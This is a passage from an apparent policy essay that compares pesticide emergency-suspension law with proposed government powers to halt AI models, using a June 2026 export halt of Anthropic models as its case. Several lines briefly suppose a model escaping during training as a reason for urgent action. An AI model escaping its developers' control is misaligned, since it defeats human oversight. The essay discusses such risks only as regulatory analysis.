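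Even a weak restraint may be better than none. Commerce was probably able to act in June because its export rules let it impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, with immediate effect. Rozenshtein called the result a "standardless export letter". A law that required even a short written finding of serious harm within a month would have given Anthropic a specific claim to dispute.

### Does the halt end?

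None of the six emergency orders against pesticides ended with the product back on general sale. The June halt ended after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos four days earlier.

This is good evidence that premise 4 can hold for AI. A developer can change a model's safeguards in two weeks, but a manufacturer cannot make dinoseb less poisonous and can only offer tighter rules on its use. The government also had a reason to settle, since Rozenshtein thought a long ban could damage confidence in the US AI industry.

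A longer halt might be permanent in practice, because a model is worth most before a better one comes out. A developer that gets its model back after a year may have little left to sell. The end of a halt may also come with conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Noqta (2026), a Tunisian technology site, reported that his letter warned the controls could return if "circumstances change" or Anthropic broke its commitments. Users got the model back with a filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often, and the government kept its leverage over the company.

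### An invented model on both clocks

Suppose AI models needed licences, as pesticides do, and that a suspension hearing took 30 days and revoking a licence took a year. Suppose also that one model causes an expected $10 million of harm each day it is in use, and is worth $6 million a day more to its users than the next best model.

The model in this case could be on the market, with attackers using it to break into companies' networks. Or it could still be in training, and unable to do harm or good until the run finishes in 90 days.

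| | Over the year revocation takes | Over the 30 days a hearing takes | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | Harm $3.65 billion, benefit $2.19 billion | Harm $300 million, benefit $180 million | Emergency |
| Training run, 90 days left | Harm $2.75 billion, benefit $1.65 billion | None of either | Ordinary |
| Same run, 15 days left | Harm $3.5 billion, benefit $2.1 billion | Harm $150 million, benefit $90 million | Emergency, if the harm is likely enough |

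Waiting for the hearing on the deployed model would cause $120 million more in harm than it would preserve in benefits. For the training run, the government could give notice at any time in the next 60 days and still have a decision before the model was finished. If it waited until only 15 days were left, it would need the emergency tier, so, as with DCPA, the government's own delay could create the emergency.

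Neither tier would apply if the developer could block more than 40% of the damage from the deployed model, or if attackers could do more than 40% of that damage with other models, because the benefits would then exceed the harm. Anthropic's tests pointed to the second possibility in June. Shell's similar argument about aldrin failed partly because there was too little heptachlor for farmers to switch to, but attackers are unlikely to face a shortage of other AI models.

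The training run would immediately become an emergency if serious harm could begin before the run finished, for example if the developer was already using early versions or the model could escape. A slower hearing would also make the run an emergency. If the hearing took the four months EPA assumed for DCPA, it would end 30 days after the run.

A 30-day hearing is therefore realistic only if much of the evidence already exists. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers publish regular risk reports and have an independent evaluator review them. Such reviews could supply that evidence for an AI hearing, as a year of earlier testimony did for the aldrin hearing.

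The word "likely" in the table raises another difficulty, because expected harm can be large even when harm is improbable. Ethylene dibromide exposed a whole country to a small risk per person, so on EPA's estimates some people would almost certainly get cancer. With AI, the $10 million a day in expected harm might represent a 5% chance of a single $55 billion accident over the 275 days after training. In the 15 days that matter in the last row, the chance would be about one in 370. The expected harm would still exceed the benefit, but a judge might reasonably refuse to call serious harm "substantially likely".

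If Congress copied the pesticide test word for word, it could rule out emergency orders against the AI accidents people fear most, but a test that any risk could meet would not limit regulators at all. A better rule would require a lower probability when the possible harm is greater. Judge Harvey's five factors allow this because they list seriousness and probability separately.

### A judge first, one fast power, or neither

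In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen object that the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would order a halt, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. They acknowledge the public's alarm. Six in ten US adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half want development paused.

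FIFRA settles the first two questions fairly well, since it gives the decision to EPA and each order lists the uses it stops. It settles the third less well. Pesticide companies waited seven years for a court to define "emergency", and an AI company could not safely wait that long.

People who want a judge to decide first, as in Anthropic's draft bill, can point to the June letter. Even supporters of a strong halt power worry about abuse. Dario Amodei argued that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein quotes him. Requiring a judge need not be slow either, because judges can grant a restraining order the same day without hearing the other side. Premise 1 therefore supports acting fast but does not show that an agency should be the one to act.

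Stanciuc reported that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about Anthropic's draft, and Hashim thought it arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The criticism covers the draft's requirement for a judge's approval, its high threshold for harm, and its closing off of other federal powers. Congress could require a judge's approval without adopting the other two provisions.

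Supporters of a single fast executive power argue that nothing guarantees companies can shut their systems down. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust AI more if someone can stop it. A single power is also simpler in a crisis, when officials may not know how long the danger will last. But the pesticide record gives some reason for doubt, because the government had a single fast power from 1964 to 1972 and banned mercury fungicides on thin evidence while leaving DDT on sale.

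Other writers oppose the idea altogether:

- The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued after the June halt that every AI model will have flaws that need patching, as all software does, and that this is not a national security crisis.
- CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, wrote that the halt hurt the people defending networks while Chinese competitors gained ground.
- CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article, warns that mandatory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government.
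- The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a similar claim about catastrophe.

The last two objections mainly concern a shutdown mechanism that companies would have to build. They are weaker against a legal power to order a halt. The June halt needed no special mechanism because the models ran on servers Anthropic could control. The objections about cost and overreaction apply to any halt power, but rejecting every bill would not prevent halts, since the government has already used export law to impose one. Rozenshtein concluded that if Washington is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set proper standards and a process.

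### Lessons for drafting

**Partial orders should rely on distinctions the company can make.** EPA could treat soil fumigation separately from grain fumigation because they were different uses with different labels. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but it became total because Anthropic could not tell which users they were. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend finding the least disruptive measure that will stop the incident. The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act lists some workable ones, such as suspending particular accounts, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. For a training run, a partial order might let the run finish but forbid anyone to use the model until the hearing ends. That would not be enough if the model could escape during training.

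**Customers need a way to be heard that does not depend on the developer.** The Next Web (2026) reported that on 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable, asked a federal court to cancel the June order. The company claimed a contractual right to the model and said its platform depended on the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling in the case before then is known.

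Under FIFRA, Legion would have needed a registrant's consent to sue. The Kill Switch Act provides review only for the company that receives the order. Letting every customer sue separately could overwhelm the courts, but customers could submit evidence to one hearing and petition for exceptions, as the dry pea growers did with dinoseb. They should not expect more than that, because even a customer who wins cannot make a developer offer the model.

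**Compensation should reward companies that contest a bad order.** Before 1988, the government paid pesticide companies for banned stock, which gave them a reason to accept a ban rather than contest it. An AI developer has no such stock to be paid for. Its customers' losses may be larger, because a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world, as McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*.

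The developer could refund customers for prepaid access, much as pesticide sellers now refund dealers. The government could pay the developer a capped sum only if a hearing found the order unjustified, which would give the developer a reason to go through with the hearing. The money should come from the Treasury rather than the agency's budget, so that the cost of one mistake does not stop the agency from acting next time.

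**An order should expire unless someone has ruled on the evidence.** EPA can meet FIFRA's 90-day limit just by issuing a notice of intent to cancel, which it can write by itself. If an AI hearing takes 30 days, a halt order could lapse after 45 days unless an independent officer had upheld it. The agency would still have to prove its case if the developer gave up its hearing. A harmful model could return because the agency missed a deadline, so a court should be able to grant one short extension.

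**A court should be able to set conditions, within limits.** In the dinoseb case, Judge Redden could lift the ban or leave it in place, but he could not keep his 12 safeguards. A judge hearing an AI case might want to restore access for hospitals while keeping a cybersecurity function switched off. Judges are not well suited to inventing technical safeguards, so the law could limit them to measures that the agency or an independent evaluator has already tested.
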